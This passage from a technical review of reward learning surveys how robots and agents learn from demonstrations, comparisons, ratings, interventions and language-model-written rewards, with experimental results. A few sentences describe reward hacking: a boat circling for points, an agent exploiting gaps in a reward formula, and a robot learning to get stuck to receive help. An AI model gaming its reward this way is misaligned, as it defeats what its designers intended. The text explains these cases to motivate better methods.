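Some reward functions predict the same signals, so no amount of data can distinguish them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions are indistinguishable for each of several kinds of data.

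In the ladder room, for instance, a second reward function could add 9 points when the avatar steps onto the first rung, subtract 1 for each step it waits there and subtract 10 when it leaves. With γ at 0.9, these changes cancel over every attempt. If the avatar leaves on the next step, for example, they sum to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A person would give the same demonstrations under either reward function. In general, *potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state that is zero once the task has ended. Here Φ is 10 on the first rung and 0 elsewhere.

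Leaving aside events that can't happen in the environment, this is what remains open:

| Unlimited data | What the data can't settle |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| Demonstrations by a noisy maximiser | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point |
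| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes more |

Clips can reveal the bonus on the ladder because a clip that ends on the first rung includes the 9 points but not the later deduction. Comparing clips of different lengths also determines the zero point, which comparing clips of equal length does not.

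Noisy comparisons can provide more information about rewards than error-free ones. Error-free answers show only which clip is better, but when people sometimes err, how often they choose the better clip also shows how much better it is. This works only if their mistakes follow the formula exactly. The program also has to know β, because doubling β and halving every reward gives the same probabilities.

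Much of this ambiguity is harmless when the agent stays in the same environment, because the remaining reward functions have the same best policies. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance, as with the gamble whose value they couldn't determine.

The ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. Suppose a drawer slides open half the time and jams half the time. Demonstrations can't distinguish a reward of 10 for sliding and 0 for jamming from the reverse, since pulling the drawer is worth 5 on average either way. If the robot moves to a kitchen where drawers never jam, pulling is worth 10 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between the two environments, the learned reward for that action could be anything. A result this strong requires rewards that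 depend on the outcome as well as the action.

Combining two kinds of signal helps only if they leave different aspects of the reward function undetermined. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the kinds they studied leave similar aspects undetermined in a single environment, so they suggest collecting data in several environments.

### Teaching in more than one environment

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, developed this idea into a method for choosing what to teach and where. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the goal and contact with lava, and that the teacher never makes mistakes. Each piece of feedback then rules out some of the possible weights.

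With unlimited feedback in one environment, comparisons rule out the most. Every demonstration, correction or emergency stop amounts to one or more comparisons, but comparisons can also rank behaviours that the other signals never compare. For example, the person who crossed the room past the vase hadn't shown which of the other two routes they preferred. With little feedback, demonstrations rule out more, since each one implies that the demonstrated actions are better than all the alternatives. In a small grid, comparisons came close to demonstrations only after 15 to 20 answers.

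Their main theorem shows when feedback from one environment is not enough to identify the right weights. Any two behaviours in an environment differ in their features by certain amounts. If a second environment allows a difference that no combination of differences from the first can produce, then some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback in the first environment but contradicts feedback in the second. For example, no amount of feedback on a robot's behaviour in a room without a vase can show how much the person cares about vases.

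The method, HSCOT, starts from a list of all the constraints that feedback in the training environments could provide. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints, then picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way. Larian and colleagues evaluated it on 50 small grid worlds and 50 grids with lava, keeping ten of each for testing, and repeated the experiment ten times. They compared it with picking the same amount of feedback at random.

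With HSCOT, the agents chose optimal routes in the unseen grid worlds and nearly optimal ones in the lava grids, whichever signal they learned from. Random feedback led to worse routes. In the lava grids, random pairs of routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so many comparisons were wasted. Even emergency stops worked better than these comparisons. HSCOT also needed fewer environments. In the lava grids, it averaged 5.5 for demonstrations and 12.0 for emergency stops, compared with 7.1 and 15.0 for random feedback.

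These experiments support choosing feedback carefully, but they don't test the theorem, because both teaching methods used several environments. The teacher was a program that knew the true reward function and could list every useful constraint. A person can't plan lessons that way, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to later work.

### People are not noisy maximisers

With two options and a positive β, the formula always gives the better one a probability above one half, so it can't describe a mistake that most people make. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give a classic example in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. After reading about Linda, an outspoken former student activist, most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Because most people make this mistake, collecting more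 answers would only strengthen it.

The formula also doesn't represent a trainer who is still working out what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the formula describes an inability to pick the best option, not learning or exploration. To represent learning, a program has to model the person's estimates of the rewards as improving over time.

Even when mistakes are random, overestimating β can make the program mistake a slip for a firm preference. Suppose the person who demonstrated the route past the vase cared about the vase but slipped up. The program then gives the correct reward function a probability of 26 percent with β = 0.3, 11 percent with β = 1, and 0.2 percent with β = 3.

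Ghosal and colleagues measured this on 10-by-10 grids with coloured squares, where the program had to infer how much each colour was worth. They scored the resulting policy by its regret, with 0 for a policy as good as one based on the true rewards and 1 for a random policy. Setting β too high increased regret much more than setting it too low. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best fits for any β, but if they make a mistake, its probability falls exponentially as β rises. With few demonstrations, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also worked best when β was deliberately set below the expert's.

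Instead of guessing, a program can estimate β for each channel. Ghosal and colleagues gave people, or simulated people, a known reward function, collected feedback based on it and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. This can help even when the mistakes aren't random. One simulated demonstrator was both short-sighted and drawn to extreme rewards:

| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Regret |
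|---|---|
| β = 1 by default | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| β estimated from known rewards | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| The exact biases | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

Estimating β did not help with demonstrators who overrated their chances of a good outcome. For some levels of this optimism, no value of β reproduced their behaviour well under any reward function.

Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons for five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating difficult by using a marker that kept sliding and moved six times a second. Estimating β reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which signal to ask for (p = 0.0001), since it could then avoid the one in which people made more mistakes. We can learn little from these p-values about how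 much trainers differ, because only seven people took part. In everyday use, it may also be hard to get people to give feedback based on rewards that aren't their own.

A single β per channel still treats every answer in that channel as equally reliable. Horter and colleagues instead set β for each answer, using a language model to estimate the probability D that the answer reflects a cognitive bias:

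β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The constant θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. An answer that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little influence on the reward model. In tests where biased answers outnumbered correct ones by three to one, a chatbot trained this way was less likely to prefer biased responses than one trained with a fixed β.

The researchers built these answers from test questions about known biases rather than collecting them from trainers. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the language model where it consistently got the direction wrong. It would be much harder to tell which of a robot trainer's preferences are biases. A trainer who always chooses the slower route may be overestimating the danger, or may just prefer a slow robot.

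## The signals compared by experiment

The number of bits in a signal is only a rough guide to its usefulness because it leaves out the time people need to give the signal. Experiments therefore have to compare signals directly, as two described earlier did. In the mazes, feedback from GUIDE's trainers worked less well than an expert-written reward. HuGE did better than a program that learned a reward function from comparisons, though the answers came from a formula rather than people.

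### Six signals from a simulated person

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of signal in ten simulated environments: six bodies that walk, run or swim, one robot arm and three driving tasks. A program supplied every signal, using the true reward and agents that had already learned the tasks:

| Signal | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment, based on its true return |
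| Comparison | Which of two segments had the higher return |
| Demonstration | A segment performed by an expert agent |
| Correction | An expert's better version of a segment, from the same starting point |
| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar situations |
| Comparison of descriptions | Which of two such groups had the higher reward |

Each signal had its own reward model, trained on 10,000 examples. Most examples were segments of up to 50 steps. A new agent then learned from the reward model by ordinary reinforcement learning.

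Comparisons are the usual choice in this field, but other signals often matched or beat them. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. In three environments, some signals produced agents as good as the experts. For the swimming robot and the four-legged Ant, every signal did much worse than the true reward.

Metz and colleagues then added errors of roughly equal size to all the signals. Reward models trained on descriptions stayed the most accurate, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that errors mostly affected pairs of nearly equal quality, so that the reward model relied more on clearer differences.

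The accuracy of a reward model was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed. For Ant, the learned rewards closely followed the true ones but the agents did badly, while for a simulated humanoid, the learned rewards followed the true ones less closely and the agents came close to the experts. A reward model that has learned advantages can look inaccurate and still score the right actions higher, and one that is accurate on recorded segments can be wrong about situations the agent reaches later. A study that checks only the reward model may therefore rank the channels in the wrong order.

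Combining all six signals by averaging their reward models matched the best single signal for the running robot HalfCheetah. For Walker2d, however, the average did no better than a typical single signal, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen signals work better together than all six.

### Equal counts, unequal effort

Using 10,000 examples of each signal tests the learning methods fairly, but some signals would take people much more effort to provide than others. At the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. If a correction took 15 seconds, 10,000 of them would take 42 hours. Descriptions did best, but a person would have to assign a number to a group of similar joint positions and forces, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such signals would be hard to collect.

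The program also had an easier job than a human judge, since it skipped pairs of segments with similar returns and judged the rest by return alone. People consider more than return. In *Residual Reward Models*, volunteers saw each segment's true return, to use as a tiebreaker, but in one kind of comparison most still preferred the segment with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Eight people who rated segments for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) often gave different ratings to segments with similar returns, and some used one of the available ratings only once. Even so, agents trained on their ratings performed nearly the same as agents trained on simulated ones.

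*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that time is a better measure for comparing kinds of feedback than the number of labels. A quick good-or-bad rating takes little effort, but the agent needs more of them. The interface matters too. For *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people spent 21 minutes comparing clips in pairs and 21 minutes comparing them in groups, using a different interface for each. They gave 86.7 percent more preferences with the group interface. Placing three clips above three others can yield nine pairs at once, although these contain less information than nine separate judgements. The group interface led to a better agent in seven of the ten sessions, but if the interfaces were equally good, a result at least this favourable would still happen by chance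 about one time in six.

Choosing better pairs can also make comparisons less tiring. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people answered questions chosen by three methods. Their median workload score was 1.83 with the method under study and 2.33 and 2.67 with the other two.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared the workload of two channels directly. Twelve people answered preference questions about a robot carrying a mug, and another twelve had taught a robot in an earlier study by moving its arm. All of them filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire:

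| | Preferences | Moving the arm by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Comparing clips was clearly less physically demanding, but no other difference was statistically significant. The results give little reason to think it is less mentally demanding, though with two separate groups of twelve, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

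The effort of giving demonstrations also varies with the method. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students practised until they felt ready to demonstrate a task. They needed less practice when they moved a robot arm by hand than when they controlled it remotely with a virtual-reality controller or a 3D mouse (p = 0.038). Whether preferences take less effort than demonstrations therefore depends on how people give the demonstrations.

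### Rating how much of the task is done

Each person scores by their own standard. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried a question with clearer reference points by asking what percentage of the task was complete. A rating of 0 means the robot hasn't started, and 100 means it has finished.

In the first of two online studies, 20 people rated progress and another 20 gave ordinary scores from 0 to 100. The two groups took about the same time (22 and 23 minutes) and reported a similar workload. In the second, two groups of 18 watched a robot make tea. The table shows their average ratings at the last step:

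| What the robot did | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table but finished | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Failed to pick up the stirrer and "stirred" without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Did the same, then went back for the stirrer | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the start | 23.4 | 91.0 |

In the last row, people gave a failed attempt a score of 91, apparently because they were judging the latest movements. A learner that treated this score as a rating of the whole attempt would learn to drop the cup. But progress ratings barely changed when the robot dropped the cup on the table and carried on, even though the cup's owner might have wanted to criticise that.

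Progress ratings would also help with the loop on the ledge. If the robot's reward is the change in progress, climbing the ramp earns 60 points and dropping off the edge loses 60, so a lap earns nothing before discounting. A trainer wouldn't have to criticize more strongly than they praise.

Yu and colleagues then set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building and recruited 40 passers-by who were unfamiliar with robots. Each used a game controller to make the arm pour a topping onto ice cream, then watched a replay that stopped ten times for ratings. Thirty-four succeeded, often by roundabout routes. Fourteen shook the jar to check the grip, and 17 poured a little first to check the aim. It would be a mistake for a program to treat these movements as errors or to copy them exactly.

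The researchers excluded two people who answered 100 to everything. Among the rest, progress ratings varied much less from person to person than scores did, with an average standard deviation of 11.6 compared with 25.5. Every failed attempt ended with a progress rating below 90, while successful ones averaged 98.8.

Some of this agreement is easy to reach. The replay stopped after every tenth of the recording, so people who answered 10, 20, 30 and so on would have agreed perfectly. The demonstrators also knew whether they had spilled the topping. The tea study is better evidence, because its raters lowered their estimates when the robot stopped making progress. Yu and colleagues did not test whether an agent learns better from progress than from scores.

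### Demonstrations first, preferences second

Demonstrations and preferences seem to complement each other, since demonstrations show roughly how to do a task and preferences can refine the result. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined them for Atari games by training a first policy on demonstrations and then learning a reward function from comparisons. Starting with demonstrations reduces the feedback people have to give in the second stage. Erdem Bıyık and colleagues (2022) instead used demonstrations to form a first estimate of what the person cares about. They then had the person make the comparisons that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty in that estimate.

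A bad demonstration can mislead the second stage. Suppose someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee keeps the mug away from a laptop but forgets to keep it away from a person sitting nearby. The program may infer that distance from people doesn't matter, and it then has to use its first questions to correct this mistake.

Merker and colleagues tried to avoid this by working out which features of the task the demonstrator had neglected. Their program discarded what it had learned from the demonstrations about those features and started from scratch on them, but kept what it had learned about the others. In simulation, this improved results by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with keeping everything.

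It also helped in the study with 12 people, and so did telling them which feature the robot was unsure about. However, the study tested only the repair of the problem and not its detection, because the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features and these participants gave no demonstrations. When people's attention is directed to one feature, their answers also no longer show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" it. In simulations with a single neglected feature, results improved at first and then declined as the robot kept asking about it.

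People can also combine demonstrations and preferences with physical corrections, in which they push a moving robot onto a better path. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained one reward model on all three. Their program makes slightly altered copies of the motion a person demonstrates and learns to score the original higher. If someone carries a cup low over a table, for example, copies that rise higher should score lower.

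Fifteen people used this method and three others to teach a robot arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from the user, and five to scoop and pour. Everyone used all four methods and had six interactions with each:

| Method | The six interactions |
|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey's | Two demonstrations, two corrections, two preferences |
| Ibarz and colleagues' | Two demonstrations, four preferences |
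| Behavioural cloning | Six demonstrations |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Six demonstrations |

The mixture of three signals produced better motions than the second and fourth methods on the table and pouring tasks, and better motions than all three other methods on the distance task. People found the four methods about equally easy to use. Teaching and training took about ten minutes with Mehta and Losey's method and with cloning, but more than 15 minutes with the other two.

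The methods also differ in how they learn, so this comparison doesn't show that three kinds of signal beat two. The Atari method relies on trial and error and normally uses hundreds or thousands of comparisons, so four were unlikely to be enough. A separate experiment with simulated people isolates the effect of the signals better, because it kept Mehta and Losey's method and varied only the signals it received. All three signals together again did best. Corrections were the most useful single signal, probably because the simulated person gave each one after seeing what the robot had learned from the last, whereas the demonstrations all came before the robot had learned anything.

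### Taking over from the robot

In an *intervention*, a person watches a robot work, takes control when something goes wrong, and then hands control back. The robot can learn from the person's movements, as it would from a short demonstration. It can learn from the timing too, because a takeover suggests that the robot was making a mistake. Some programs also treat the absence of a takeover as approval.

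Interventions can teach things that people struggle to demonstrate. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021), participants taught a robot arm to pick up an object and put it down quickly. Their fastest demonstration took 3.9 seconds, and most took more than 5. By correcting the robot over several rounds, they reduced its time to 3.4 seconds on average and 2.2 at best.

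The timing of a takeover is harder to interpret than most programs assume. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. The robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times, but it had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. This contradicts the common assumption that people react to a bad action. It fits the tea study, in which people could tell that a robot was busy without making progress.

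People also judge robots by their record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes. For half of them, the robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of attempts without help, and for the other half in only 25 percent:

| | Good robot | Bad robot |
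|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people "corrected" | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The researchers had expected people to trust the good robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people instead held it to a higher standard and gave the bad one the benefit of the doubt. People missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, so fatigue doesn't explain the missed corrections.

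In Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings, people's movements were worse during takeovers than in ordinary demonstrations. The takeover movements also often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Copying them exactly could leave the robot with two conflicting strategies, even though each works on its own.

Q-OIL therefore treats an intervention mainly as a suggestion about what to try. It adds a bonus to the reward for the person's actions and runs reinforcement learning on the task's own rewards. If the bonus is 1 and γ is 0.99, ordinary Q-learning would pass 0.99 of it back to the action that got the robot stuck, so the robot would learn to get stuck in order to receive help. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of each action's value. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices, while the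 other leaves it out and is used for all predictions about the future. The bonus then applies only to the corrected actions themselves, and its influence fades as the robot needs less help. The method's success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

The same recordings are useful for judging simulated trainers. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by their results with real people, then with each of three simulated people. A simulated person who steps in when progress stalls produced the same ranking as the real people, while one who reacts to single bad actions produced a ranking that matched less well. The first had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it on human data, but the result still shows that the choice of simulated person can change which method appears best.

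Interventions save time because the person acts only when the robot is in trouble. In *PreferenceFlow* (2026), a model trained on interventions steers an existing robot policy without changing it. Average success on four tasks was 69 percent without interventions, 78.5 percent with ten intervention episodes per task, and 90.5 percent with fifty. The first ten episodes added 9.5 points, and the last ten added only 1.5.

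An operator who decides when to intervene has to watch the robot even while it is succeeding. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) instead uses a program that compares the camera images and the robot's planned movements with recordings of successful attempts, and hands control to the operator when they repeatedly fail to match. In tests on real two-armed robots, the operator spent less time in control than when people chose when to step in, and the retrained robot succeeded more often. Collecting more full demonstrations would have taken substantially more of the operator's time.

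### Practice with a verdict at the end

Physical Intelligence combined most of these signals in one robot. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, began with a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. This gives the robot its own estimate of progress.
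3. The program uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action and labels it positive or negative. It labels all the expert's corrections positive.
4. The policy trains on everything, including the bad actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works alone, its input asks for positive actions.

The number of successful attempts per hour more than doubled for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and the failure rate roughly halved. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

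The verdicts and the practice alone account for some of this improvement. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of 300 attempts without any interventions raised successes per hour by 50 percent. In another test, the robot often made the mistake of folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without interventions, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. Each attempt needed one verdict from a person, which is the simplest form of evaluative feedback.

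The effect of the interventions is less clear. The robot's output doubled as it learned to assemble boxes with interventions, but it was also practising, and Amin and colleagues didn't test the task without interventions. They explain that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts don't correct it consistently, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. They therefore rely on interventions for large mistakes and on practice for the details.

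That division of labour fits Teegavarapu and colleagues' findings, but labelling every correction positive fits them less well. The policy will learn the clumsy corrections along with the good ones. This may do little harm when trained operators step in only to prevent disasters, but more when an ordinary user makes the corrections.

### Replacing the person

Programs can now supply many of these signals. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this most directly for interventions, using a program that steps in automatically, guided by a single human demonstration. The paper compares how long a real robot had to train before it succeeded every time with this method and with an established one that uses human interventions. The automatic version needed the same time or less on five of six tasks. The tasks were jobs like inserting a plug, where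 one good demonstration covers most of what the robot has to know. A task that has many acceptable solutions, or that changes while the robot is doing it, would be a harder test.

Results for other channels depend on the task, as the model-made attention maps and the step labels from Fable 5 showed.

*SPEAR* uses a vision-language model instead of a person to compare clips. The model doesn't get tired, but it sees the same images a human judge would and may be misled by the same clips.

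Language models can write reward functions too. A person describes the task in words, the model turns the description into code, and an agent trains on that reward. The person doesn't need to know how to program, but the code can still leave out something nobody thought to mention. If the description of CoastRunners said only that the boat should score points, the boat would still go in circles. The person has to watch the trained agent and decide whether it did what they meant, so their job changes from writing the reward to evaluating the behaviour.

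### The channels side by side

The evidence in the last column comes from people's signals, except in the row on written rewards.

| Signal | What it requires of the person | What it conveys | Main failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, criticism and scores | Watching the agent and judging it, live or after each attempt | How good the behaviour was | The learner misinterprets the number and may go in loops | GUIDE, with 50 untrained trainers, beat plain reinforcement learning in two mazes |
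| Preferences | Watching two clips and choosing one | Which behaviour is better overall | People choose what looks better than it is | 700 comparisons per task nearly matched the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks (Christiano and colleagues) |
| Goals | Knowing the next step and naming it in terms the agent understands | What to achieve next | The agent can't reach the goal, or reaches it in an unwanted way | The *π0.5* robot did clearly worse without the steps that experts had chosen |
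| Recorded gaze | Demonstrating the task with an eye tracker | Where the useful information is | Irrelevant glances, or too much weight on gaze in training | Average success rose from 48.1 to 58.6 percent over 18 real-robot tasks (*GazeAct*) |
| Deliberate pointing | A click, a box or a look at the right object | Which object matters | The person leaves something out, or the reason stays unclear | Players who could point needed 55 percent fewer actions to teach the robot Sophie |
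| Interventions | Watching the robot and having the skill to take over | Where the robot fails and one way to recover | Late, missed or clumsy corrections | 50 episodes per task raised average success from 69 to 90.5 percent (*PreferenceFlow*) |
| Demonstrations | Skill at the task and at controlling the robot | A complete way of doing the task | Errors compound in situations the person never showed | Training on demonstrations brought success at folding T-shirts and shorts close to the maximum (Amin and colleagues) |
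| Written rewards | Programming skill and foresight, or a careful description for a model | A score for every situation the agent can reach | The agent exploits whatever the formula leaves out | An expert's reward beat the average human trainer in GUIDE's mazes |
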